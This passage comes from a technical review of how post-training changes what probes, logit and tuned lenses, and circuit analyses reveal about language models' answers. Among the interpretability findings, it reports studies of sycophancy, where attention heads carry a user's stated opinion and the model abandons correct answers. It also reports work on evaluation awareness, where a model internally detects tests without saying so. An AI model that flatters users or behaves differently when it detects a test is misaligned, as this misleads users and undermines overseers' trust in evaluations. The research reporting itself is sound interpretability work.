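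### Judging who wrote a text

Probes on the open models separated AI texts from human ones well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. The models' own answers separated them much less well. Each cell gives d′ for the base model and then for the final post-trained model.

| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
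| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The average change over the six model families was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval of [−0.56, −0.11]. Starting from zero, a fall of that size takes the AUC from 0.50 to about 0.41. (The last value in the table is doubtful because the model's answer mass was only about 0.30.)

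The change varied a lot between prompts. Laubrock repeated the test with a paraphrased prompt and with the question placed before the text. The average change across all three prompts was −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three. With the question first, the families differed so much that the average decrease was no longer statistically significant.

In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same binary answer to more than 95% of the texts, which looks like a threshold problem. Only the log-odds show that several models also ranked the texts backwards.

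One likely reason is that the signs of AI authorship differ between kinds of text. A probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chats backwards, with a median d′ of about −0.5. Most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI authorship, but in the chats the human messages had more long words and adjectives. A model can therefore score below zero by applying the same criteria to every kind of text, even if it isn't misreading an internal "authorship" signal. Labelled examples in the prompt helped somewhat. With 16 of them, the base version of Gemma 3 4B reached 0.48 on the chats, while the post-trained version was still at −0.27.

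The probes show that ordinary differences in vocabulary and style can be decoded from the model's internal representations, but they don't show that the model has a concept of AI authorship. A classifier that only counted words reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chats, above the median probe, and an AUC of at least 0.99 on the other two corpora.

### What a stated base rate does to the log-odds

In another test, the prompt stated what share of the texts came from an AI. If that share rises from 20% to 80%, the prior odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. A judge following Bayes' rule should therefore raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16 ≈ 2.77 nats for every text.

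The base models' log odds moved too little, by 0.18 to 1.40 nats on average. After post-training, five of the six models moved too much, by 3.67 to 10.93 nats. Gemma 3 4B went from 0.18 to 10.65 nats, which means the same sentence multiplied its odds by 1.2 before post-training and by about 42,000 after. OLMo 3 Think hardly changed, going from 1.17 to 1.21 nats.

Much of this is a change of scale, because the post-trained models' log-odds also varied far more from text to text. Relative to that spread, the base rate's effect grew much less. The effect also depended on wording. When the sentence named the share of human texts first, the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell to 5.61 nats, and in OLMo 2 the relative effect no longer grew with post-training. The shift also differed more between texts after post-training, whereas a pure threshold shift would be the same for every text. Researchers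 who read a chat model's log-odds as a posterior probability therefore can't assume that the model combines stated facts and evidence in the right proportion.

### Negated statements, where post-training helped

Laubrock can't share the German texts because the newspaper articles are confidential, the summaries are under copyright, and the students have not been asked for consent to publish their messages. He therefore repeated the main analyses on public data, 748 pairs of negated statements about cities. In one pair, "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true and "The city of Bokaro is not in India" is false. The readout was the log-odds of "True" over "False". With 748 pairs, d′ can be at most 4.54.

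| Model | Probe, base → final | Answer, base → final |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 0.80 → 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | −0.88 → 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 → 4.34 | 0.06 → 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 1.97 → 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 4.54 → 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 → 4.31 | 4.54 → 3.80 |

In this comparison, probes could decode whether the statements were true in all six base models, but the answers of four of them reflected that information poorly or not at all. Post-training corrected this. The low scores of the two Gemma base models are less certain because their answer mass was below 0.30, but OLMo 2 and Apertus do not have this problem. OLMo 3's AUC fell slightly after post-training but stayed above 0.99.

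The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to nearly every statement. A threshold shift could explain that bias, but their log-odds also did a poor job of ranking true statements above false ones. A second probe suggests a reason. It was trained on affirmative statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and in both base models it tended to rank false negated statements above true ones (d′ = −1.28 and −1.43), as would be expected if it had learned whether the city and country belong together and missed the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, a probe trained the same way tended to rank the true negated statements higher (d′ = 0.69 and 3.05). Whether the base models' answers to individual statements followed the signal their probes picked up has not been tested.

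Fine-tuning also improved the scores when the statement came before the question. In this order, the base models did even worse, at −0.14 for OLMo 2 and −2.13 for Apertus, and the fine-tuned models reached 3.42 and 4.54.

Post-training made much less difference for affirmative statements about diverse facts. The OLMo 2 base model had a d′ of 1.79 on these, against 2.15 for the probe, so post-training had little unused information to bring out. The base models' answers fell short of their representations on negated statements, which require the model to combine a fact with a "not". A researcher who validated this readout on the Apertus base model would have rejected it, although it works perfectly on the post-trained version.

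A third judgement was whether a hotel review was genuine. Probes reached a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0, while the answers stayed between 0 and 0.86. Post-training raised the score for some models and lowered it for others. Its most consistent effect was to weaken the base models' bias toward treating positive reviews as more truthful than negative ones.

### Where in the network the change occurs

For OLMo 2 and Apertus, public checkpoints show when the answers changed. On the textbook summaries, Apertus's d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during supervised fine-tuning and stayed near zero through three more stages. OLMo 2's d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 in the same stage and ended at −0.44. But supervised fine-tuning improved the answers on negated statements.

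Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, to find the layers involved. This works without further training because both checkpoints, which have 32 layers each, descend from the same base model. The table gives d′ on the textbook summaries.

| Combination | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
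| Base layers below, fine-tuned layers above | 0.59 (first 8 layers) | −0.01 (first 16 layers) |
| Fine-tuned layers below, base layers above | −0.50 (first 8 layers) | −0.48 (first 6 layers) |

The lower layers determined the result in both models. If post-training had changed only the last step from representation to answer, the upper layers should have determined it. For negated statements, layers 9 to 16 were the important ones. But the stitched models don't always behave like a mixture of their parents. The Apertus hybrid with a d′ of −0.50 did worse than either parent, so the method shows which weights can produce the change but not necessarily where the computation differs. On the chats, using the base model's early layers removed the effect of fine-tuning, but using the fine-tuned model's early layers did not reproduce it.

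Activation patching shows where in the prompt the change occurs. Both checkpoints process the same prompt, and the experimenter then overwrites the internal states of one with those of the other at chosen positions. Information about a text can reach the answer only through the positions after it, which hold the question and the cue "Answer:". At layer 16, giving the fine-tuned Apertus the base model's states for the text left its d′ near zero, at −0.11. Giving it the base model's states for the positions after the text raised d′ to 0.41, almost the base model's score. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

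In the lower layers, results differed more between models. Inserting the fine-tuned model's states for the text itself into the base model transferred none of the change in OLMo 2 but 22% to 46% of it in Apertus. For negated statements, the states at positions after the statement carried the repair from about the middle layer onward in all four models tested. In earlier layers, the statement's own states transferred up to 82% of the repair in OLMo 2, 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the new encoding.

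Probe results suggest the same division. On the authorship texts, a probe trained on one version of a model and tested on the other lost at most 0.15 of d′ on average at the text's positions. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, the loss in the upper layers was 0.7 to 1.9. In four of the six families, newly trained probes also did worse at that position on at least one corpus after post-training. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, d′ on the textbook summaries fell by 0.90. So some information became harder to decode at the last position, even though the text itself remained well represented.

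### Two thousand labelled judgements

Post-training may improve a judgement when the training data contain valid examples of it. The fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus each include more than 2,000 requests to judge statements true or false, but a keyword search found no requests to judge whether a text came from an AI. This difference is consistent with the opposite results for the two tasks, but it can't establish the cause.

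Laubrock therefore fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. In some conditions, he added 1,994 judgements of German news texts, with labels that were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that formal texts come from an AI. The table gives the d′ of the answers, averaged over three runs.

| Test texts | No added judgements | Correct labels | Random labels | Stereotype |
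|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts like the training texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.35 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | −0.29 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on news and textbook texts but made them worse than chance on the chats. Probes still decoded the authorship of the chats about as well as in the base model (1.32 against 1.42), so the training had not removed the information.

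The model seems to have learned to base its answers on the features that distinguish AI from human news, but in chats those features indicate the wrong author. To test this, Laubrock applied a probe for news authorship from the original base model to each chat. The probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. A word-count classifier trained on the same news correlated at only 0.32 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels. Those answers thus followed something the base model already represented, beyond simple word counts.

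The experiment shows that a small amount of data can determine which internal signal an answer follows. It doesn't explain the decline after the official fine-tuning of OLMo 2, because the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce it. Those conversations were about 2% of the original data, and the experiment trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights.

### When the threshold is the whole problem

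Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most gaps between probes and answers come from a badly placed threshold. They asked chat models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others had a single change that made it invalid. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

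| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of written answers | AUC of log-odds | AUC of probe | Accuracy with a fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

In the smallest model, the log-odds already contained most of the information the probe found, and moving the cut-off recovered much of it. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average log-odds moved from 4.6 standard deviations above the cut-off to almost exactly on it, and accuracy rose to about 81%. The 8B model instead scored low because 113 of its replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

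Post-training did not cause the threshold problem, since the base version of the 0.6B model also answered "YES" nearly always, while its log-odds had an AUC of 0.91. With the same completion prompt, the post-trained version's AUC was only 0.60. Villuri and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar format, but Laubrock measured the same kind of decline in ranking with identical prompts. The post-trained 4B model kept an AUC of 0.981.

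Villuri and colleagues also found a case that no threshold can explain. When they replaced "YES" and "NO" with the arbitrary labels "B" and "A", the 4B model's AUC fell to 0.03 (a d′ of about −2.7) with one order of the options, and their fitted threshold did not help. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a related reversal in three other models. Some directions in a model's activations detect a concept correctly, but adding them pushes the output away from that concept.

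Villuri and colleagues' work also supports the caution about word counts. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. A probe can be accurate just because wrong answers look different from correct ones.

### Knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained models on four properties, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To study factual knowledge, they paired false and true statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They copied internal states from the true statement into the false one, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the log-odds toward "TRUE". In the Llama models, the maps of these shifts for the base and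 post-trained versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on every dataset, so post-training seems to leave the facts in the same places.

States copied from the base model into the post-trained model nearly always worked, but states copied in the other direction often failed. Post-training apparently kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

On six datasets, truth probes trained on the Llama base model classified statements in the final model about as accurately as the final model's own probes did, with differences from −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training generally preserves the representation of truth. But the six datasets appear to consist of affirmative statements, so this test would have missed the change that Laubrock found for negation.

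Refusal was different. The refusal direction is the average difference between a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. Adding the final Llama model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the base model's direction still produced 85% refusals, so much of its effect must have disappeared in a later stage or through differences between the recipes. (The fine-tuned model came from Tülu 3 and the final one from Meta.)

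To study confidence, Du and colleagues looked at entropy neurons, which scale the logits up or down without changing their order, much like the sampling temperature. Base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so these neurons do not explain the overconfidence of chat models. This comparison of weights leaves open whether the neurons activate more or less strongly after post-training.

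### Existing mechanisms, used differently

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) examines why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. In three of five models, resetting eight heads to the outputs they produce without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers. These heads already exist in the base models, and copying the base model's weights for them into a post-trained model barely changed its behaviour.

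The result again depended on the prompt format. In a chat template, post-training seemed to make four of six models more likely to follow hints, because most base models rarely answered correctly in that format and so gave few correct answers that a hint could change. In plain text, base models often followed the hints, and post-training reduced the effect in four of the six. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, was enough to make it follow hints in the chat format.

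The last stage of reinforcement learning then increased the effect of hints on the answer's probability in 12 of 13 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after that stage. With one kind of hint, the swap moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's behaviour. Like Laubrock's patching, this suggests that post-training changes which parts of the prompt influence the answer. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) supports this with 12 fine-tuned behaviours. Inserting the fine-tuned model's stored states for the preceding text into the base model could transfer a behaviour, and the reverse swap could remove it.

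Post-training can also strengthen a representation without making the model write about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a prompt was a test. In the 7B Olmo 3 line, the base model's probe direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the post-trained ones, which were nearly identical to each other. The signal became easier to decode after post-training, but its correlation with what the model wrote about being tested never exceeded 0.15. Post-training can also change the layer at which information becomes usable. In tests of sentence structure, *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) found that the layer with the strongest effect on the answer came about ten layers later in instruction-tuned models than in base models, though a probe could still find the information at the earlier layer.

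### What would count as a change in knowledge

A change in a model's answers does not by itself show that its knowledge has changed. Post-training corrected the answers on negated statements that the base models already represented correctly, and the news labels reversed the answers on chats even though probes could still decode who wrote them. The small transformers with exactly known belief states also kept information that no longer affected their choices. To show that a model has lost knowledge, a researcher would have to find that newly trained probes fail too.

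A successful probe doesn't show that the probabilities lack the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose the right answer is 0 or 1, the logit for 0 is always 0, and the logit for 1 is −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model always answers 0. A probe could be right on every error, but so could a classifier that uses only the logit for 1. A fair test therefore compares the probe with a classifier trained on the logits.

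The test used Pythia 1.4B, a small base model that had to recall which task belonged to which name in a list. On the questions the fully trained model got wrong, the classifier trained on internal states had no detectable advantage over the one trained on logits. With about 20 training examples per answer, the test could have missed a modest difference.

In OLMo 2 7B, the representation and the answers improved together on this task. Supervised fine-tuning cut errors from 194 to 58 in 400 trials and raised the probe's accuracy from 78.7% to 95.3%. DPO and reinforcement learning then had little further effect.

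A probe trained on the base model can overstate how much information a model loses in later training. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an Olmo 3 model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The accuracy of a probe trained on the base model fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. When probes were retrained at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 79.2%, so about half of the apparent loss came from using an outdated probe.

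## Readings from inner layers and from circuit analyses

A lens, such as the logit lens, applies the model's own output matrix to its inner states, so unlike a probe it doesn't need labelled examples. Researchers use lenses to find the layer at which an answer becomes the most likely one. Circuit analyses measure how much a single component, such as an attention head, changes the output. Lenses and circuit analyses both depend on the output distribution, so post-training can change their results even where the inner states stay the same.

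### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Let h be the state at some layer and W the output matrix. Just before applying W, the model normalises the state, which divides it by its size. The logit lens does the same to the earlier state:

logits = W · norm(h)

The logit lens shows the output the model would give if all later layers added nothing. At the last layer, it therefore reproduces the model's actual distribution exactly, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) confirmed for every prompt it used.

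The readings from earlier layers are less reliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that the logit lens assumes inner states are in the format the output layer expects, and they may not be. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens. At most layers its average distribution differed from the final one by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, while the final distributions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues argue that such a bias rules out treating the sequence of layers as a belief that updates on evidence, because one could predict which way the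 belief would move next.

Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix A and a constant vector b:

logits = W · norm(A h + b)

Fitting A and b means minimising the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's, using ordinary text without labels. The fitted lens was much less biased than the logit lens, and its predictions were closer to the model's final output.

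Later results are less favourable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared the two lenses on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma by how readable the answer was among each lens's ten most likely tokens. The tuned lens did not improve on the logit lens in any of the six models, although the differences were small. The study also applied both lenses to function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. Even in the model where the tuned lens helped most, over 94% of the tokens the lens produced from these vectors were unrelated to the correct output. A state can therefore influence the answer without either lens showing it.

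### What a lens inherits from post-training

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final distribution. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a study of sycophancy, describes this as an advantage because it keeps the lens from picking up information the model does not use. For the same reason, a lens fitted on an overconfident chat model learns to be overconfident too.

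Suppose that at layer 20 the logit lens gives "Canberra" 70% and "Sydney" 30%, both before and after post-training, because post-training changed only the last few layers. Those layers now turn such states into 99% and 1%. A tuned lens fitted on the chat model is trained to match the final 99%, so it raises the log-odds at layer 20 from 0.85 to 4.60 if it can. (The normalisation cancels any overall scaling of the state, but A and b can achieve the same effect by shrinking the parts that don't separate the two answers.) The tuned lens would then show about 99% at layer 20, although the near-certainty arises only in the last few layers.

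A lens fitted on the base model avoids this. It shows roughly what the base model would predict from the chat model's state. This helps find changes in the states, but it can miss information that the chat model stores in a new format.

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested whether a lens fitted on LLaMA 13B also works on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. They copied the lens's layer corrections and kept Vicuna's own output matrix. On assistant conversations, the transferred lens matched Vicuna's final output about as well as a lens fitted on Vicuna. On web text, it was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. They conclude that fine-tuning hardly affects the representations the lens uses, but the gap at the worst layer was about 1 bit per token, since a token covers three or four bytes of English text.

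Vicuna had only supervised fine-tuning, so the test provides little evidence about models trained with reinforcement learning. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that preference training made small changes spread across all layers. It conjectures that the KL penalty is the reason, and that fine-tuning without one permits large changes concentrated in late layers. If so, lenses should transfer less well to models trained without the penalty, as in many current recipes.

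The position in the text may also matter. Belrose and colleagues averaged over all positions, but researchers usually apply a lens at the last one, where the answer appears. In Laubrock's authorship tests, probes moved between base and post-trained models lost little performance at the text's own positions but a great deal at the last position in the upper layers. Averaging over a whole document could hide a similar loss at the last position when a lens is moved between models.

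The text used to fit a lens is another source of error. RLHF models give very high probabilities to their own stock phrases but not to human text, so a lens fitted on web pages is trained on few examples of the distributions the model produces inside a chat template.

Even a well-fitted lens may not measure what researchers want. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) applied the tuned lens to Llama 3 8B and four chat models and recorded the layer at which each settled on its answer. The correlation between settling later and being wrong was positive in 97% of cases but below 0.3 in 80% of them, so the layer is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

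### What the final logits retain

A lens is worth the trouble only if inner layers hold something that the output lacks. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information survives at each stage in three post-trained models that accept images. They showed a model a picture of simple objects and asked, for example, "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word". They then trained probes to recover facts about the picture from four sources:

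- the inner states, using the best layer
- a tuned-lens trajectory, which gives the logits of "Yes" and "No" at every layer
- the final logits of "Yes" and "No" alone
- a larger set of the highest final logits, with as many numbers as the trajectory

The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, where the larger set has about 70 logits. The first two columns show accuracy, and the last shows the average error in counting the other objects in the picture.

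| Source | Colour of the object | Size of the object | Error in count of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Inner states | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Lens trajectory, "Yes" and "No" | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Final logits, "Yes" and "No" | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| About 70 highest final logits | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |

Probes recovered almost nothing about colour from the two answer logits, but they recovered as much from 70 final logits as from the inner states. The logits are a linear function of the last layer's normalised state, so each additional logit provides another measurement of that state. Probes given only the 20 highest logits for each question, the limit some APIs impose, still reached an accuracy between 0.37 and 0.48 on colour.

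When the log-odds between two answer words don't reveal the information, other tokens' logits may still contain it, and reading them requires no access to inner layers. Fedzechkina and colleagues also warn that confidence measures may pick up such irrelevant details. Their study includes no base models, so it can't show whether post-training changes how much of this information remains.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

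*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons change a model's confidence with almost no effect on its answer. These neurons have large weights, but they write to directions of the state that barely affect the logits, because the output matrix maps them to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional state.

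Normalisation causes this effect. Suppose the part of a state that affects the logits has length 5 and the part that doesn't has length 0. Dividing by the total length scales the first part to length 1. If an entropy neuron adds 12 to the second part, the total length becomes √(5² + 12²) = 13 and the first part shrinks to 5/13. Every log-odds shrinks by the same factor, so a log-odds of 2.6 becomes 1.0 and a probability of 0.93 becomes 0.73.

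To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, once normally and once with the normalisation's divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, estimates a component's contribution to the answer by multiplying its output by the output matrix. It leaves out changes in the divisor, so it misses these neurons.

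The same study found a second kind, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in text. This moves the prediction toward or away from the tokens' overall frequencies. Unlike entropy neurons, they change the log-odds between a common and a rare token, so a change in their activity could also reorder a readout's items.

Small changes to the logits can still have a large effect on the predicted distribution. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, changed the final states of ten base models along the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least. The logits moved less than they did under random changes of the same length, but the predicted distribution changed several times as much on average. This happened because the few most likely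 tokens, such as "cup" and "glass" after a sentence about pouring milk, differ a lot along these directions, while the rest of the vocabulary does not. The pattern was similar in the post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Stolfo and colleagues used a narrower set of directions and checked that removing entropy neurons rarely changed the top token, so the two results are compatible. But a researcher can't infer from the directions alone that a neuron affects only confidence.

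Du and colleagues compared weights and ruled out entropy neurons as the cause of chat models' overconfidence. In three model families, eight or nine of the ten clearest candidate neurons were the same in the base model and the final chat model, and their measure for comparing the shared neurons differed by at most about 2%.

But similar weights don't guarantee a similar effect. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed the top three such neurons from versions of GPT-2 Medium. The entropy changed a lot in the original model and less after ordinary fine-tuning. It did not measurably change in a version fine-tuned to work without normalisation, as expected for neurons that work through the normalisation divisor. To settle the question for chat models, researchers would need to run the same removal experiment on a base model and its chat version and compare the activations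 on the same text.

The confidence a model states in words appears to depend on other parts of the network. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced overstated confidence in instruction-tuned models to components in the middle and late layers. Steering those components in Qwen2.5 7B reduced the calibration error of its stated confidence from 0.647 to 0.068 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. This doesn't show that token probabilities have the same cause.

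### The same effect on two probability scales

In a circuit analysis, a researcher changes one component of a model and measures how the output responds. If the response is measured as a change in an answer's probability, its size depends on the probability before the intervention. The table shows the effect of an intervention that adds 1 nat to the log-odds of an answer.

| Log-odds | Probability | Increase in probability |
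|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 2.20 → 3.20 | 0.90 → 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 4.60 → 5.60 | 0.99 → 0.996 | 0.006 |

Suppose an attention head adds 1 nat to a token's log-odds in both the base and the chat model, but the token's probability starts at 0.50 in the base model and 0.99 in the chat model. If we measure the head's effect as a change in probability, post-training seems to have reduced it by a factor of almost 40, even though the head still adds 1 nat.

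The log-odds avoid this because they are linear in the final normalised state z. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) shows that the log-odds of two tokens equal z · v, where v is the difference between their rows in the output matrix. If an intervention changes z by Δz, the log-odds change by Δz · v, whatever the starting probability.

KL divergence, another common measure of effect size, doesn't solve the problem. For two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, Xu's formula for small changes reduces to

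KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p) · (change in log-odds)²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.50 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the same small intervention has a measured effect about 25 times smaller in the more certain model.

This affects how one interprets published results. *Semantic Gravity Wells* told models not to use a particular word and measured its probability. Among the prompts where the model used the word anyway, the instruction lowered the average probability from 0.94 to 0.86, which the paper calls "barely lower". In log-odds against all other tokens, that is a drop of about 0.94 nats, enough to take a word from 0.50 to 0.28. Where the model obeyed, the drop was from 0.93 to 0.22, or about 3.9 nats. The instruction was much weaker in the failures, but it was not ineffective. (These figures convert averages, so they are approximate.)

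Du and colleagues' truth-steering experiment has a related limitation. They added a truth direction to the activations and scored the change in the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", as a share of the largest possible change. In the final Llama model, the base model's direction scored within 0.04 of the model's own direction on all six datasets. This shows that both directions can flip answers, but once an answer has flipped completely, the score is nearly the same whether the direction moved the log-odds by 10 nats or 20.

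Measuring a head's contribution in log-odds also has a weakness, because post-training can change their scale. If post-training triples every log-odds, each head's contribution triples too, but no head becomes more important relative to the others. Dividing each contribution by the total effect under study removes this change of scale.

### Heads that retrieve answers and heads that carry opinions

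Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used such a ratio in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* to study why chat models give up correct answers. They took science questions from MMLU that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user said, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". In a control prompt without an opinion, they swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one.

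They first applied the logit lens at the last position of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, comparing only the four answer letters. All four stayed near 25% up to layer 16, and then the model's eventual answer rose sharply. This suggests that the opinion has no influence before layer 17. Activation patching showed otherwise. The researchers copied the last position's state, one layer at a time, from the prompt without an opinion into the prompt with one, and calculated

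recovery = (Δ patched − Δ opinion) / (Δ plain − Δ opinion)

where Δ is the log-odds of the original answer over the suggested one. A value of 0 means that patching changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference. Recovery began to rise around layer 12, so the opinion had already reached the last position several layers before the lens showed any sign of it. With the swapped letters, recovery began only at layer 17. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model first registers which answer the user prefers and later retrieves an answer, and that the lens detects only the second step.

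Patching single heads separated the two steps. Heads in the late layers affected the answer both when the prompt included an opinion and when the letters were swapped, so they seem to retrieve answers in general. A few earlier heads affected the answer only when the prompt included an opinion. Patching the four strongest of these reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Mostly the same earlier heads were involved when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, so simple copying is an unlikely explanation.

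To see what post-training had changed, they repeated the head measurements on the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The slope in the table comes from regressing each head's effect in the tuned model on its effect in the base model, so a slope of 1 means no overall change.

| Heads | Shared among the ten strongest | Correlation | Slope | Average effect of the ten strongest, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
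| Late, retrieving answers | 9 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.12 → 0.12 |
| Early, carrying opinions | 7 | 0.68 | 1.33 | 0.05 → 0.12 |

Post-training barely changed the retrieval heads but strengthened the opinion heads, most of which already had this role in the base model. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that the heads behind hint-following exist before post-training. Sharper outputs can't explain the increase, because multiplying every log-odds by the same number leaves the recovery ratio unchanged.

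The size of the increase is less certain. The ten early heads in the last column are the strongest in the tuned model, and choosing them this way favours heads whose measured effect happened to be high in that model. The slope uses all the early heads and suggests an increase of about a third. The prompts were also in a chat template for the tuned model and in plain text for the base model, and Gupta and colleagues found that this difference alone can change how readily a model follows a hint. The recovery ratio measures the share of an opinion's effect that passes through a head, so a larger ratio doesn't by itself show that opinions sway the tuned model more.

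## Tests of corrections

Post-training can change a readout's scale, its threshold or the order in which it ranks items, and each change needs a different correction. Most published corrections address the scale, because overconfidence is easy to notice and comparatively easy to fix.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

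pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution, and a T below 1 sharpens it. Researchers choose the T that minimises the average surprisal of the right answers to a set of questions.

With two options, the formula reduces to p = σ(log-odds/T). Dividing by T only rescales the log-odds, so it changes the probabilities but not their order. It also leaves log-odds of zero at zero, so T can't correct a threshold shift. Correcting one requires a second constant b, giving p = σ((log-odds − b)/T).

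With more than two options, temperature scaling still preserves the order of the options within a question, but it can change how questions rank by the probability of their top answer. Suppose a model gives its top answer 0.60 on one question and splits the rest evenly among three other options. On another question, it gives 0.55 to the top answer and 0.45 to one other option. At T = 2, the top answers have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.53, so the second question now ranks higher.

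A temperature that suits one kind of question may not suit another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures for four models trained with RLHF or DPO. They fitted them on either general question-answering data or multiple-choice questions like those in the test. The table gives the ECE on the multiple-choice test.

| Model | No correction | T from general data | T from matching data |
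|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
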